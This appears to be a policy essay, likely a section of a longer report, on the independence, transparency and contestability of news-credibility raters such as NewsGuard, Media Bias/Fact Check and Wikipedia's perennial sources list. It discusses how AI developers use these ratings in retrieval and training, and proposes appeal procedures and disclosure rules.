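NewsGuard replies that this work tracked disinformation from hostile states such as Russia and China. It says the government was buying information about false claims and had no say in any outlet's score. The distinction is real, because the catalogue of false claims and the outlet ratings are separate products.

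Some conflict of interest remains. A defence ministry has strong views about which outlets mislead the public on Ukraine, and NewsGuard rates outlets that cover Ukraine. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued both NewsGuard and the US government in 2023, arguing that the Pentagon contract made the company an arm of the state. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025 and held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. The ruling doesn't show whether having the Pentagon as a client influenced NewsGuard's rating of Consortium News.

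There is no public evidence that either payment changed a score. Still, a company that rates domestic news would have been wiser to refuse the money, because readers can't see whether an analyst went easier on the Pentagon's view of a war. The contracts also gave NewsGuard's opponents an easy criticism. In a November 2024 post, Ferguson cited the State Department's funding in the same sentence as the supposed boycotts. NewsGuard had the federal government as a client in 2021, but this evidently didn't protect it from a federal investigation in 2025.

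### Which safeguards answer which threat

| Threat | Safeguard | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A large client threatens to leave | A cap on each client's share of income | A rule that affects every client in an industry |
| A client or outlet presses an analyst about a score | A ban on sales staff taking part in ratings | Managers changing the criteria to suit clients |
| Owners put growth before accuracy | Independent directors who appoint and dismiss the head of ratings | Directors who share the owners' outlook |
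| An analyst hopes for a job at a rated outlet | A review of that analyst's scores if they take one | Favours to outlets that never offer a job |
| A rater's tests promote its own products | An outside body that sets and grades the tests | Selective advertising of the results |
| Officials punish a rater for its opinions | Constitutional protection, and money set aside for lawyers | Lost clients and long delays |

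A cap on each client's share of income would have helped Meta's fact-checkers more than NewsGuard. Even with hundreds of advertisers, each providing no more than 1% of its income, NewsGuard could still have reached many of them through the same six agencies. The FTC placed restrictions on all six in little more than a year. A rater should therefore count the separate channels its income comes through, and earn some of it from readers, schools or researchers whom an order to advertising agencies wouldn't affect.

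Any rater could separate sales from ratings immediately and at little cost, but this protects individual scores better than the method behind them. At the credit rating agencies, the pressure to keep market share came partly from senior managers, who could apply it without discussing a particular bond. The board matters because it can constrain those managers. NewsGuard's directors could, for example, forbid contracts with defence and intelligence agencies, and require an outside vote before the company changes a criterion in a way that benefits a client.

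None of these internal rules would have stopped the FTC's demand. Only a court could do that, and the process was slow even for Media Matters, which won. It got its injunction almost three months after the demand arrived and its settlement nearly nine months later. NewsGuard had handed over most of what the FTC wanted before suing. A small rater without a free-speech group to represent it might have given in, so a legal defence fund is almost as important as the constitutional right.

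AI developers could reduce their influence over the raters they hire by paying into a common fund, with an independent board choosing the raters and paying them for several years at a time. No developer could then punish a rater by cancelling a contract. Congress considered a similar plan for credit ratings. But if the developers also agreed to exclude the same low-rated outlets, the FTC might see the agreement as a new "Brand Safety Floor". That risk would be lower if the fund paid only for producing the ratings and each developer decided separately whether to use them.

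## Transparency about ratings and their use

An independent rater can still make mistakes, and outsiders can catch them only if they can see how it works. Certifiers and AI developers can disclose four things:

- the criteria, meaning the rules for scoring an outlet
- the evidence behind a particular score
- the clients who use the ratings
- the effect of a score inside an AI system.

A newspaper that sees only the criteria knows that NewsGuard deducts 12.5 points for handling corrections poorly, but not which errors the analyst found. If it also sees the evidence, it can dispute the deduction. From a client list, it could learn which chatbots might use the score, but not whether the score had kept its articles out of any answers.

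### What the rating firms disclose

NewsGuard publishes reasons why a site might pass or fail each of its nine tests, and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) publishes what every mark from 0 to 10 means. The most important judgement is still vague. NewsGuard fails a site that publishes false content "at a significant level", but it gives no number, so outsiders can't easily check its different verdicts on Newsmax and China Daily. A fixed number would be crude, since a false claim about a vaccine matters more than one about a film's box office. NewsGuard could instead publish a set of borderline cases with its reasons for passing or failing each one.

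NewsGuard puts its evidence in a written review called a Nutrition Label, which gives examples, the outlet's comments and the names of the writer and editors. The rated outlet can see its own label. Other readers need either a subscription, which costs $4.95 a month according to NewsGuard's FAQ, or a product that includes the labels.

A NewsGuard subscription costs less than $60 a year, so the price stops few people from checking a single outlet. The terms of use are a bigger obstacle to checking thousands, because a subscription covers only personal use. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a public dataset of news articles for misinformation research, included NewsGuard's labels and described the ratings as free. The next edition, *NELA-GT-2019* (2020), dropped the labels because NewsGuard had changed its terms. Researchers can still license the data, as Lühring and colleagues' study shows, but anyone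 who wants to repeat their work also needs access.

NewsGuard has a decent reason not to give everything away, since a rater that does so needs another source of income, perhaps the outlets it rates. It could release its scores after two years. NewsGuard changes a typical score about every 570 days, so this delay would protect much of the data's commercial value and still let researchers look for past mistakes.

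MBFC publishes its reports on its website and promises to explain there any misinformation its own reviewers find. It also publishes totals, which allow a quick check of its explanations. In July 2026, MBFC's *About This Data* counted 1,231 right-leaning sources with low credibility and 527 left-leaning ones. MBFC attributes the gap partly to people submitting more right-leaning sites for review. But it had labelled about 4,170 sources as right or right-centre and 3,210 as left or left-centre, a ratio of 1.3 to 1, while the ratio among low-credibility sources was 2.3 to 1. The number of submissions therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, although the categories don't match exactly. MBFC's other explanations include networks of more than 1,000 right-leaning sites that often imitate local newspapers. Testing those explanations would require reading the individual reports.

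Neither firm publishes a full list of clients. NewsGuard's FAQ mentions "AI companies" among its licensees, and MBFC's *Data API*, the sales page for its database, suggests using the ratings as a quality signal in AI and search products. MBFC asks people who use its cheaper, limited service in public to credit it with a link. The page mentions no such rule for the commercial customers whose products might reach millions of people, though their contracts may include one.

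A rater that names its clients exposes them to pressure from low-rated outlets and, as the FTC's investigation of NewsGuard shows, from governments. It would be fairer to ask large AI developers to name their raters. That would give users the information they need without exposing every school or small advertiser that buys the same data. Raters may not know how their ratings affect a chatbot anyway, as NewsGuard's experience with Microsoft showed.

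### Wikipedia's public list

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a far more open record, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* (usually called the perennial sources list), which summarises their debates about sources that come up often. Its main categories are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should almost never cite the source) and blacklisted (the software blocks links to it).

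A debate usually starts when an editor raises a source on a public noticeboard. If the source is contested, editors can open a formal request for comment. An editor who took no part normally closes the debate by writing a statement of what the participants agreed, which stands until a newer request for comment overturns it. In 2024, about 120 editors spent two months debating the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism. It was judged generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the closing statement, but is still listed as generally reliable on other subjects, such as extremism in the United States.

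The list links to these debates, gives the year of the latest one and marks an entry as stale after four calendar years without discussion. It can also rate a source differently by subject, which a single NewsGuard score can't do. The editors have also discussed other raters. They agreed that Wikipedia articles shouldn't cite Ad Fontes on an outlet's reliability or political lean, and they reached no consensus on AllSides.

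An open record can also show how little work went into a rating. A source can qualify for Wikipedia's list after two discussions with two participants each, so the same two people could account for an entry. In Archive 11 of the list's talk page, an editor complains that some entries depend on very old discussions or on only a few people. Two people is not unusually few for a rating. NewsGuard assigns one analyst to a site and has editors review the result, and MBFC's primary editor has the final say on every rating. Unlike with those two services, anyone can see when a Wikipedia entry is weak.

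Members of the US Congress have repeatedly criticised Wikipedia's neutrality since 2025. A letter released in spring 2025 by the Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz (2025), a Democratic congresswoman, cited the Anti-Defamation League's list of 30 "bad faith editors" and asked about foreign interference. It welcomed Wikipedia's decision to ban eight editors from changing articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but said more was needed to keep the site free of bias. The League has a stake in this, because Wikipedia's editors had downgraded it as a source the year before.

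In August 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, about organised attempts to manipulate articles. It asked for names, IP addresses and other identifying details of editors whom Wikipedia's elected arbitration committee had acted against. The letter didn't mention Wikipedia's source list, but the request is relevant to it because many of the people who debate sources use pseudonyms. A pseudonym can hide a conflict of interest that a NewsGuard byline might reveal, but it also protects a volunteer who has no company lawyer and argues against a powerful outlet. Wikipedia can look for coordinated accounts without giving politicians editors' names, so the case for handing them over is weak.

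In October 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized the list in a letter reproduced in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. He objected that the list rates CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. He also contrasted the top rating of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning civil rights group, with the blacklisting of the conservative Heritage Foundation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Cruz presses Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology*, he also asked how Wikipedia decides the categories.

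Like NewsGuard's critics, Cruz infers that ratings are unfair because they are unequal. Wikipedia's list also rates some left-wing sites, such as AlterNet, as generally unreliable. But he is right that the list matters for AI. Developers train their models on Wikipedia, and the list influences which sources its articles cite, so it can affect a chatbot even if the developer has never looked at it.

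Jacob Rogers, a lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, replied that Cruz had misunderstood who is in charge. He said that volunteers set the editorial policies in public and that anyone who dislikes a source can join the discussion (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*). This answers the charge of central control but not of bias, because volunteers who debate sources may not resemble the public. Wikipedia's rules also limit how critics can recruit people who agree with them. In June 2026, Wikipedia banned its co-founder Larry Sanger after he tried to enlist his followers in a campaign to change its rules on viewpoints. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), by a long-standing Wikipedia editor, argues that his draft project was allowed but his methods broke rules meant to keep discussions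 fair. Such rules stop an outlet from sending its readers to vote, but they also make it harder for an underrepresented group to change who takes part.

### What an AI developer would have to publish

For a newspaper to learn whether a rating affected it, the developer would need to disclose:

- the rater and the product, such as NewsGuard's outlet scores or its catalogue of false claims
- the version of the data
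- the stage at which the system uses it, such as training or retrieval
- the rule, such as a cut-off at 60 points, and the treatment of unrated sites
- how answers differ with and without the rating.

Stating which version of the ratings was used is easy. *Friends as Sensors*, for example, says it used NewsGuard's database from September 2024. It's also necessary, because ratings and methods change. MBFC introduced its current method in January 2025 but applies it to older entries only as it reviews them again, so two grades in the same download may come from different methods. According to *Updates to Ratings*, NewsGuard records changes in a note at the bottom of each label, so an outlet that knew the date of a developer's copy could work out whether the chatbot was still using an old score.

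The last item requires an experiment. The developer runs the same questions twice, with the same model and stored web pages, and switches off only the rating for one of the runs. Suppose a chatbot ranks pages by the method described earlier, multiplying each page's match with the question by a number for its source's credibility, and reads the top three.

| Page | Match with the question | Credibility | Score with the rating |
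|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.440 |
| Blog | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| National newspaper | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Broadcaster | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.585 |
| News agency | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.600 |

The rating moves the local newspaper from first place to last, so the chatbot reads the national newspaper, the news agency and the broadcaster instead.

The local newspaper would also want to know whether a corrected credibility rating would get it into the top three. If the rater raised its rating to 0.70, it would score 0.56, which is still too low. It needs a rating above 0.73 (0.585 ÷ 0.80). The developer can check this by changing only the newspaper's rating.

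One question proves little, so the developer would need to run perhaps 1,000. A chatbot's answers also vary from run to run. If the chatbot cites the local newspaper 60 times in one run without the rating and 52 times in another, a fall to 50 with the rating could be chance, while a fall to 20 almost certainly isn't. The developer could pick questions on which the rating makes little difference, so someone outside the company should choose them.

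None of this needs new technology, because the software already calculates a ranking for every question. If developers object that publishing their formulas would help spammers, they could give each outlet its own results in private, much as Google already tells website owners how often their pages appear in its search results. A developer that buys its search results would also need information from the supplier. For instance, a company using Bing's results might not have known that NewsGuard's ratings affected those results.

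For training data, the same experiment would mean training a large model twice, once with the low-rated outlets and once without. This is extremely expensive, and the result might still be unclear, because two training runs can differ by chance and a model trained without the local newspaper may have learned the same facts from a news agency. Developers can try the comparison on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones. Fine-tuning is easier to test because it starts from a finished model and costs much less, although the developer would still have to do it twice.

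A developer can at least publish which websites it removed or down-weighted before training, and which version of the ratings it used. An outlet could then see how the developer treated it and whether a correction to its rating came too late for training, though not whether any answer changed. If a rater raises an outlet's score in June, a retrieval system can use the new score the same day, but a model trained in January keeps the effects of the old score until the developer retrains or replaces it.

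### Do published criteria help outlets cheat?

The main objection to publishing criteria is that outlets will meet them as worded without improving their journalism. Both firms' scoring systems make this possible. A site that fails NewsGuard's tests on false content, responsible reporting and corrections, and discloses nothing about its owner, advertising, editor or writers, scores 22.5. If it adds the missing pages and labels its advertisements, it gains 25 points, for a total of 47.5, without changing its stories.

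A chatbot that blocks everything below 60 would still exclude this site, but one that ranks pages in proportion to their scores would give it more than twice its previous weight. A cut-off therefore offers some protection against this kind of cheating, unlike a ranking.

MBFC's scoring has no such protection, as its worked example shows. The outlet in it has four failed fact checks, poor sourcing and little transparency, and its total of 5.45 earns a "mixed" grade. If the outlet disclosed everything, its total would fall by 1.75 points to 3.70, which is "mostly factual". Vykopal and colleagues' study of chatbots would then have counted the outlet as credible, even though its errors and sourcing were the same.

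Some adaptation is legitimate. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after talking to its analysts, though its count doesn't show how many became more accurate. Readers benefit from knowing who owns a site even if its accuracy stays the same. NewsGuard has also anticipated some tricks, so a site can fail the corrections test for correcting errors only because NewsGuard found them, or for quietly deleting false claims.

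Secret criteria would make cheating harder at first, but honest outlets wouldn't know what to fix, and critics couldn't tell a double standard from a strict rule. Developers would be buying scores without knowing what they measured. A determined outlet could also compare hundreds of scored sites and guess which features raise a score, so the criteria might not stay secret.

Random audits let auditors publish their rules and hide only which articles they will check. If 5% of an outlet's articles are fabricated, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and the outlet can't change those odds by adding a staff page. Checking 60 articles from each of NewsGuard's 35,000 sources would mean 2.1 million checks. Auditing 2% of the sources would take 42,000, less than half the number of articles and shows that Ad Fontes has rated. A 2% chance of an audit would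 deter few hoax sites, so auditors should give the outlets that chatbots cite most a higher chance of selection.

Giving accuracy more weight is cheaper but less effective. Suppose MBFC cut the weight of transparency from 25% to 10% and raised that of failed fact checks from 40% to 55%. The outlet in its example would start at 5.0, and disclosure could improve its score by only 0.7 points, to 4.3, but that would still move it from "mixed" to "mostly factual". The change would also make MBFC depend more on which outlets fact-checkers choose to examine, and an outlet they ignore would benefit most. Raters should therefore start with the audits, which would give them a better measure of accuracy before they increase its weight.

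## How a rating can be contested

An audit can find that a rating is wrong, but this helps the outlet only if somebody then changes the score. Contestability is the practical ability of affected parties to challenge a rating and have it corrected. It has six parts:

- Notice: the outlet learns that someone has rated it or is about to.
- Reasons: it learns which rule it broke and on what evidence.
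- Reply: it can answer, preferably before the rating appears.
- Review: someone other than the original rater considers the answer.
- Deadline: the reviewer has to decide by a fixed date.
- Remedy: the correction reaches the places where the rating did harm.

An appeals process can offer most of these protections and still fail if it takes too long. A newspaper that wins its appeal two years after chatbots stopped using it as a source may already have closed.

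### What the raters offer

| Part | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Meta's fact-checking programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tries to contact the outlet before failing it on any criterion | None promised in its FAQ | A notification once a post has a rating |
| Reasons | A written review, which the outlet can read free | A public report with linked evidence | The fact-checker's article |
| Reply | Before and after publication | The owner can object | The publisher can send a correction or dispute |
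| Review | The company's own editors and chief executives | A different researcher, but the owner has the final say | The fact-checker that issued the rating |
| Deadline | None stated | None in its FAQ | Seven days for the publisher to appeal |
| Remedy | A new score and a note explaining it | A new rating and a note | A changed or removed rating |

NewsGuard gives outlets the best chance to reply. It prints their comments in its reviews and promises, in *Why Should You Trust Us?*, to post any complaint and answer it publicly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the company's founders sometimes spent hours on the phone with publishers, arguing over details such as a site's corrections policy.

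The process worked for the Daily Mail. NewsGuard gave the newspaper's website a red label in August 2018 but, according to Nieman Lab, didn't hear from the newspaper until the following January, when the label was getting publicity through Microsoft's mobile browser. A senior executive at the newspaper then disputed the rating point by point. NewsGuard admitted it was wrong about several criteria, including false content and deceptive headlines, and turned the label green within weeks. The executive had also said that the site published 144,000 articles in a year, and NewsGuard accepted that volume matters because it affects how likely a reader is to see something false on a given day.

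The news app NewsBreak got much less from its complaint. Jin (2024), in *NewsBreak.com*, objected on the company's behalf that NewsGuard had picked out three old articles and a video from an app that carries over 100,000 items a day. Jin also argued that NewsBreak is a platform, which would normally mean no score instead of the 12.5 it received. In its published reply, NewsGuard said only that its review already addressed these issues. Perhaps it did, and Jin concedes that the company removed the flagged war stories once it received a report. But people without a subscription can't read the review, so they can't see why volume helped the Daily Mail and not NewsBreak.

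NewsGuard's published process doesn't include an outside reviewer who could check whether it treats such arguments consistently. The chief executives who approve each review also argue with publishers about it. The European Union's code of practice on disinformation, which NewsGuard signed in 2022, calls for raters to allow independent audits. In its report for 2025, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the company responds to this point by describing its own criteria and editors, and doesn't mention an audit.

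Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a far smaller operation. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in August 2024, lists three volunteers and no paid employees. Having a different researcher review an objection is better than asking the same one to reconsider, but Dave Van Zandt, the sole owner, makes every final decision. MBFC reviews high-traffic sources every year and others every two or three years, so an unreported error could last until the next review.

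Meta's programme set a firm deadline for publishers but a much softer one for fact-checkers, whom Facebook asked to acknowledge an appeal within one business day, not to decide it by then. A publisher with ratings from several fact-checkers might have to contact each of them. Individual fact-checkers add some review of their own. For example, Science Feedback's *Corrections policy* sends major concerns to the organisation's director, so the decision remains internal.

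### How often complaints succeed

There is very little data on how ratings are contested. The Ukrainian fact-checker StopFake (2024) says that people who appealed its labels in 2023 typically expressed disagreement without identifying an error. That is believable, since anyone who dislikes a label can complain, but StopFake was judging appeals against its own work.

NewsGuard's published figures mostly measure improvement by outlets rather than mistakes in its ratings. Under the EU code, it reports how many outlets moved from untrustworthy to trustworthy after exercising their right to be heard. It reported 12 European sites in 2025 and said that all of them had improved their practices. In the Daily Mail's case, by contrast, NewsGuard decided that it had made mistakes itself. The report doesn't include the number of complaints NewsGuard received or upheld.

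Even the count of improved sites is puzzling. NewsGuard's *More Than 2,100 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2022) put it at 2,141, or 25.4% of the 8,414 sites rated by then. By the end of 2025 the count had risen by only 89, to 2,230, while the number of rated sites had grown to 12,258. The share had therefore fallen to about 18%, although NewsGuard still tells publishers that nearly a quarter of sites have made changes to get a higher score. The company also says that 69 French-, Italian- and German-language sites improved their ratings in 2025 alone. That is consistent with a rise of 89 in three years only if many of those sites had already been counted as improved, or if almost no others improved in that time.

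A rater could clear this up by reporting each year how many complaints it received, how many it upheld, how long it typically took to decide, and how many scores it changed because it had been wrong.

### Consortium News v. NewsGuard

An outlet that can't persuade a rater can sue, as Consortium News did. NewsGuard first rated the site in August 2022 and gave it 47.5 points, failing it on false content, responsible reporting and corrections. The disputed claims included that the United States had organised a coup in Ukraine in 2014, that neo-Nazis had great influence there, and that Ukraine's government had committed genocide in the Donbas region.

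In *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG*, Lauria (2025), the editor-in-chief of Consortium News, gives the site's side of the dispute. Before the rating appeared, the site sent NewsGuard a 7,500-word reply, but the company didn't change its mind. Lauria complains that NewsGuard relied on six articles from an archive of about 25,000, and that a sample of six has a margin of error of 40 percentage points. That margin is correct for six articles drawn at random, but NewsGuard was looking for false claims, not estimating what share of the archive was false.

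His comparison with Common Dreams, which NewsGuard scores at 100, is more interesting. Consortium News had reprinted a Common Dreams article on Ukraine word for word, so the same text appeared in search results beside a perfect score at one address and a failing score at the other. This can happen whenever a firm rates outlets instead of articles, so it doesn't prove a mistake, but an appeal panel could ask NewsGuard to explain it.

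The lawsuit made two claims:

1. The Pentagon's contract for work on NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims made the rating government action, which violated the site's freedom of speech.
2. NewsGuard had defamed the site by saying that it published false content and failed to meet journalistic standards.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed Consortium News's suit against the US government and NewsGuard in March 2025. The First Amendment restrains the government, so Consortium News had to show that officials were connected to NewsGuard's rating of it. Failla noted that three of the disputed claims also appeared in the catalogue, but she ruled that this was not enough to make NewsGuard a state actor. Bloomberg Law's *US, NewsGuard Avoid Consortium News’ Trustworthiness Rating Suit* (2025) adds that the First Amendment claim against the government failed because of sovereign immunity, the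 rule that people can sue the state only if it consents.

On defamation, Failla held that the ratings were protected opinion and compared them to restaurant reviews. She also found that Consortium News had not shown malice, which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility.

Courts can decide whether a rating's factual claims are false, but they can't settle matters of opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a speaker can't escape liability for a false factual claim by calling it an opinion. An outlet might therefore win if a rater falsely reported that the Russian government owned it. It would have much more trouble challenging a rating that said it "fails to adhere to several basic journalistic standards", especially if the rater explained its reasons. An outlet that counts as a public figure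 must also prove malice, so it could lose if the rater's false claim was an honest mistake.

The cost of losing deters most outlets from suing anyway. New York law lets defendants recover their legal fees from people who bring weak lawsuits over public speech. According to Lauria, NewsGuard said it would seek up to $400,000 if Consortium News appealed and lost. The site instead agreed to pay $65,000 and not to appeal. If the appeal had a 10% chance of success, its expected cost would have been up to $360,000, and a win might only have sent the case back to the lower court. Meanwhile, NewsGuard had cut the site's score to 35 because it now also failed the site on separating news from opinion.

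The court never decided whether the site deserved 47.5 points. That is frustrating for the site, but letting a judge order a higher score would be worse, because a government official would then be ruling on which news is accurate. Raters also need this protection against hostile regulators. Courts could still help indirectly by enforcing contracts. If a rater promised its clients to decide every appeal within 90 days, a judge could rule on a missed deadline without assessing anyone's journalism.

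### What raters could copy from the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a much clearer route when a platform removes their post or makes it less visible:

1. The platform sends a statement of reasons, which covers the facts, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal.
2. The user has at least six months to file a free internal complaint, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software.
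3. The user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It normally decides within 90 days and charges the user little or nothing, but its decision isn't binding.

The European Commission reports that users have challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since 2024, and that platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. These rates don't show how often platforms are wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Some users also win by default when a platform fails to supply the post. Still, many decisions change on review, and very few users take their disputes to an outside body.

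Raters could copy all three steps, and the workload would be manageable. If 2% of the sites in NewsGuard's database appealed each year, an outside panel would have about 245 cases. Non-binding decisions would suit American law because the rater would keep its right to its own opinion. The rater would publish the panel's decision beside the score, and developers could choose which to follow. The Act lets platforms stop dealing with people who keep filing plainly unfounded complaints, and the panel would need the same power because hoax sites would appeal too.

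Other parts of the system work because a platform acts on a particular post from a particular account, so it knows whom to notify and can restore the post. A chatbot may leave a newspaper out of thousands of answers without having any dealings with it, and nobody can add it to answers already given. The Act's appeal rights cover what people post on a platform, so they probably don't help a newspaper that a chatbot leaves out.

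Platforms take part in outside appeals because the law requires it. Raters would need another reason, most realistically a commercial one. Large developers could refuse to license ratings that can't be appealed to an outside body.

### Correcting a rating after training

A successful appeal changes the rater's database. Whether it changes a chatbot depends on where the developer used the score.

Suppose a small newspaper deserves 67.5 points from a rater that uses NewsGuard's criteria. An analyst overlooks the newspaper's corrections page and takes off 12.5 points, leaving it with 55. A developer requires a score of at least 60 for sources in both its search system and its training data.

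| Date | Event | Search system | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | The rater publishes the score of 55 | Excludes the newspaper | No effect yet |
| 2 February | The developer filters its training data | Excludes it | The new model will never see its pages |
| 9 March | The newspaper complains | Excludes it | Training continues |
| 7 April | The rater corrects the score to 67.5 | Includes it after the next update | No change |
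| 1 July | The developer releases the new model | Includes it | Lacks its pages |
| February 2027 | A successor trained on new data comes out | Includes it | The successor has its pages |

The newspaper was missing from search for 12 weeks. But the model with the gap came out almost three months after the correction, and it stayed the developer's newest model for another seven months. Other companies may use it for longer. If the developer published the model's weights, it could not recall the copies.

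The search system can partly make up for the newspaper's absence from the training data by finding its current pages. However, models tend to favour names they were trained on, so the model might still pass over the newspaper. Fine-tuning on the wrong score would be worse than leaving the newspaper out, because it would train the model to avoid it. A smaller model trained on that model's answers could learn to avoid it too.

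Real corrections can take longer than the 12 weeks in this example. The Daily Mail kept its red label for about five months. The Daily Economy's *Who Fact Checks the Fact Checkers?*, a hostile account, describes a NewsGuard employee demanding a correction or retraction from a medical news site in February 2020 over a headline about a possible laboratory leak of the coronavirus. NewsGuard corrected its own written reviews on the subject 16 months later, which is long enough for a developer to train a model and replace it.

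The easiest remedy is to date each version of a score. AllSides' *Media Bias Verification Log* already lists the firm's reviews in chronological order. If developers named the version they had used, a similar log for every score would show the newspaper which models had relied on the mistaken version. The log would not change those models.

Raters should also notify their licensees of each correction and say why the score changed. If a site was unreliable in January and improved by April, the developer was right to leave out its January pages. If the rater was wrong in January, those pages should go into the next training run. The developer can't tell which happened from the new score alone. The developer might also be able to train an existing model further on the missing pages, though the result may not match a model that had them from the start.

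The strictest remedy is to use ratings only where developers can withdraw them, such as in search and in labels beside citations. This prevents the problem, but developers would still filter their training data, probably with private lists that outlets could not see or appeal against.

As a compromise, developers could let a rating affect training only once the appeal period has ended and no appeal is pending. In the example, a 90-day wait would have kept the newspaper in the training data. Developers could also exclude only sites that several raters place near the bottom of the scale, where the evidence for the ratings is strongest. For sites in the middle, where 12.5 points can decide the outcome, they should use ratings only in search.

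### Who speaks for users?

All these procedures depend on somebody complaining. A user who asks about a town's water supply and gets an answer that omits the local newspaper's investigation has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The newspaper may not know either, and by the time it finds out, the user has acted on the answer.

Outlets also represent users poorly, because they contest only the scores they consider too low. A careless outlet with 90 points can mislead a chatbot's users more than an honest one with 55, but it has no reason to appeal against its score. If complaints from outlets were the only source of corrections, ratings would drift upwards. An outlet can gain money as well as readers from a higher NewsGuard score, because NewsGuard pays the publishers that its own chatbot cites.

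Under the Digital Services Act, someone who reports an illegal post can appeal if the platform leaves it up, and users can ask a non-profit organisation to act for them. NewsGuard lets readers send feedback on a rating and says its staff review every message, but readers have no right to a decision. An appeal panel could give them that right, including when they think a score is too high.

This still wouldn't help people who don't know that a source is missing. Someone has to look on their behalf, and a consumer group or a library association could do so if developers gave it the list of excluded outlets and a random sample of questions, answered both with and without the ratings. When an exclusion made an answer worse, the group could bring the appeal itself, even if the outlet had closed or never knew it had a score.
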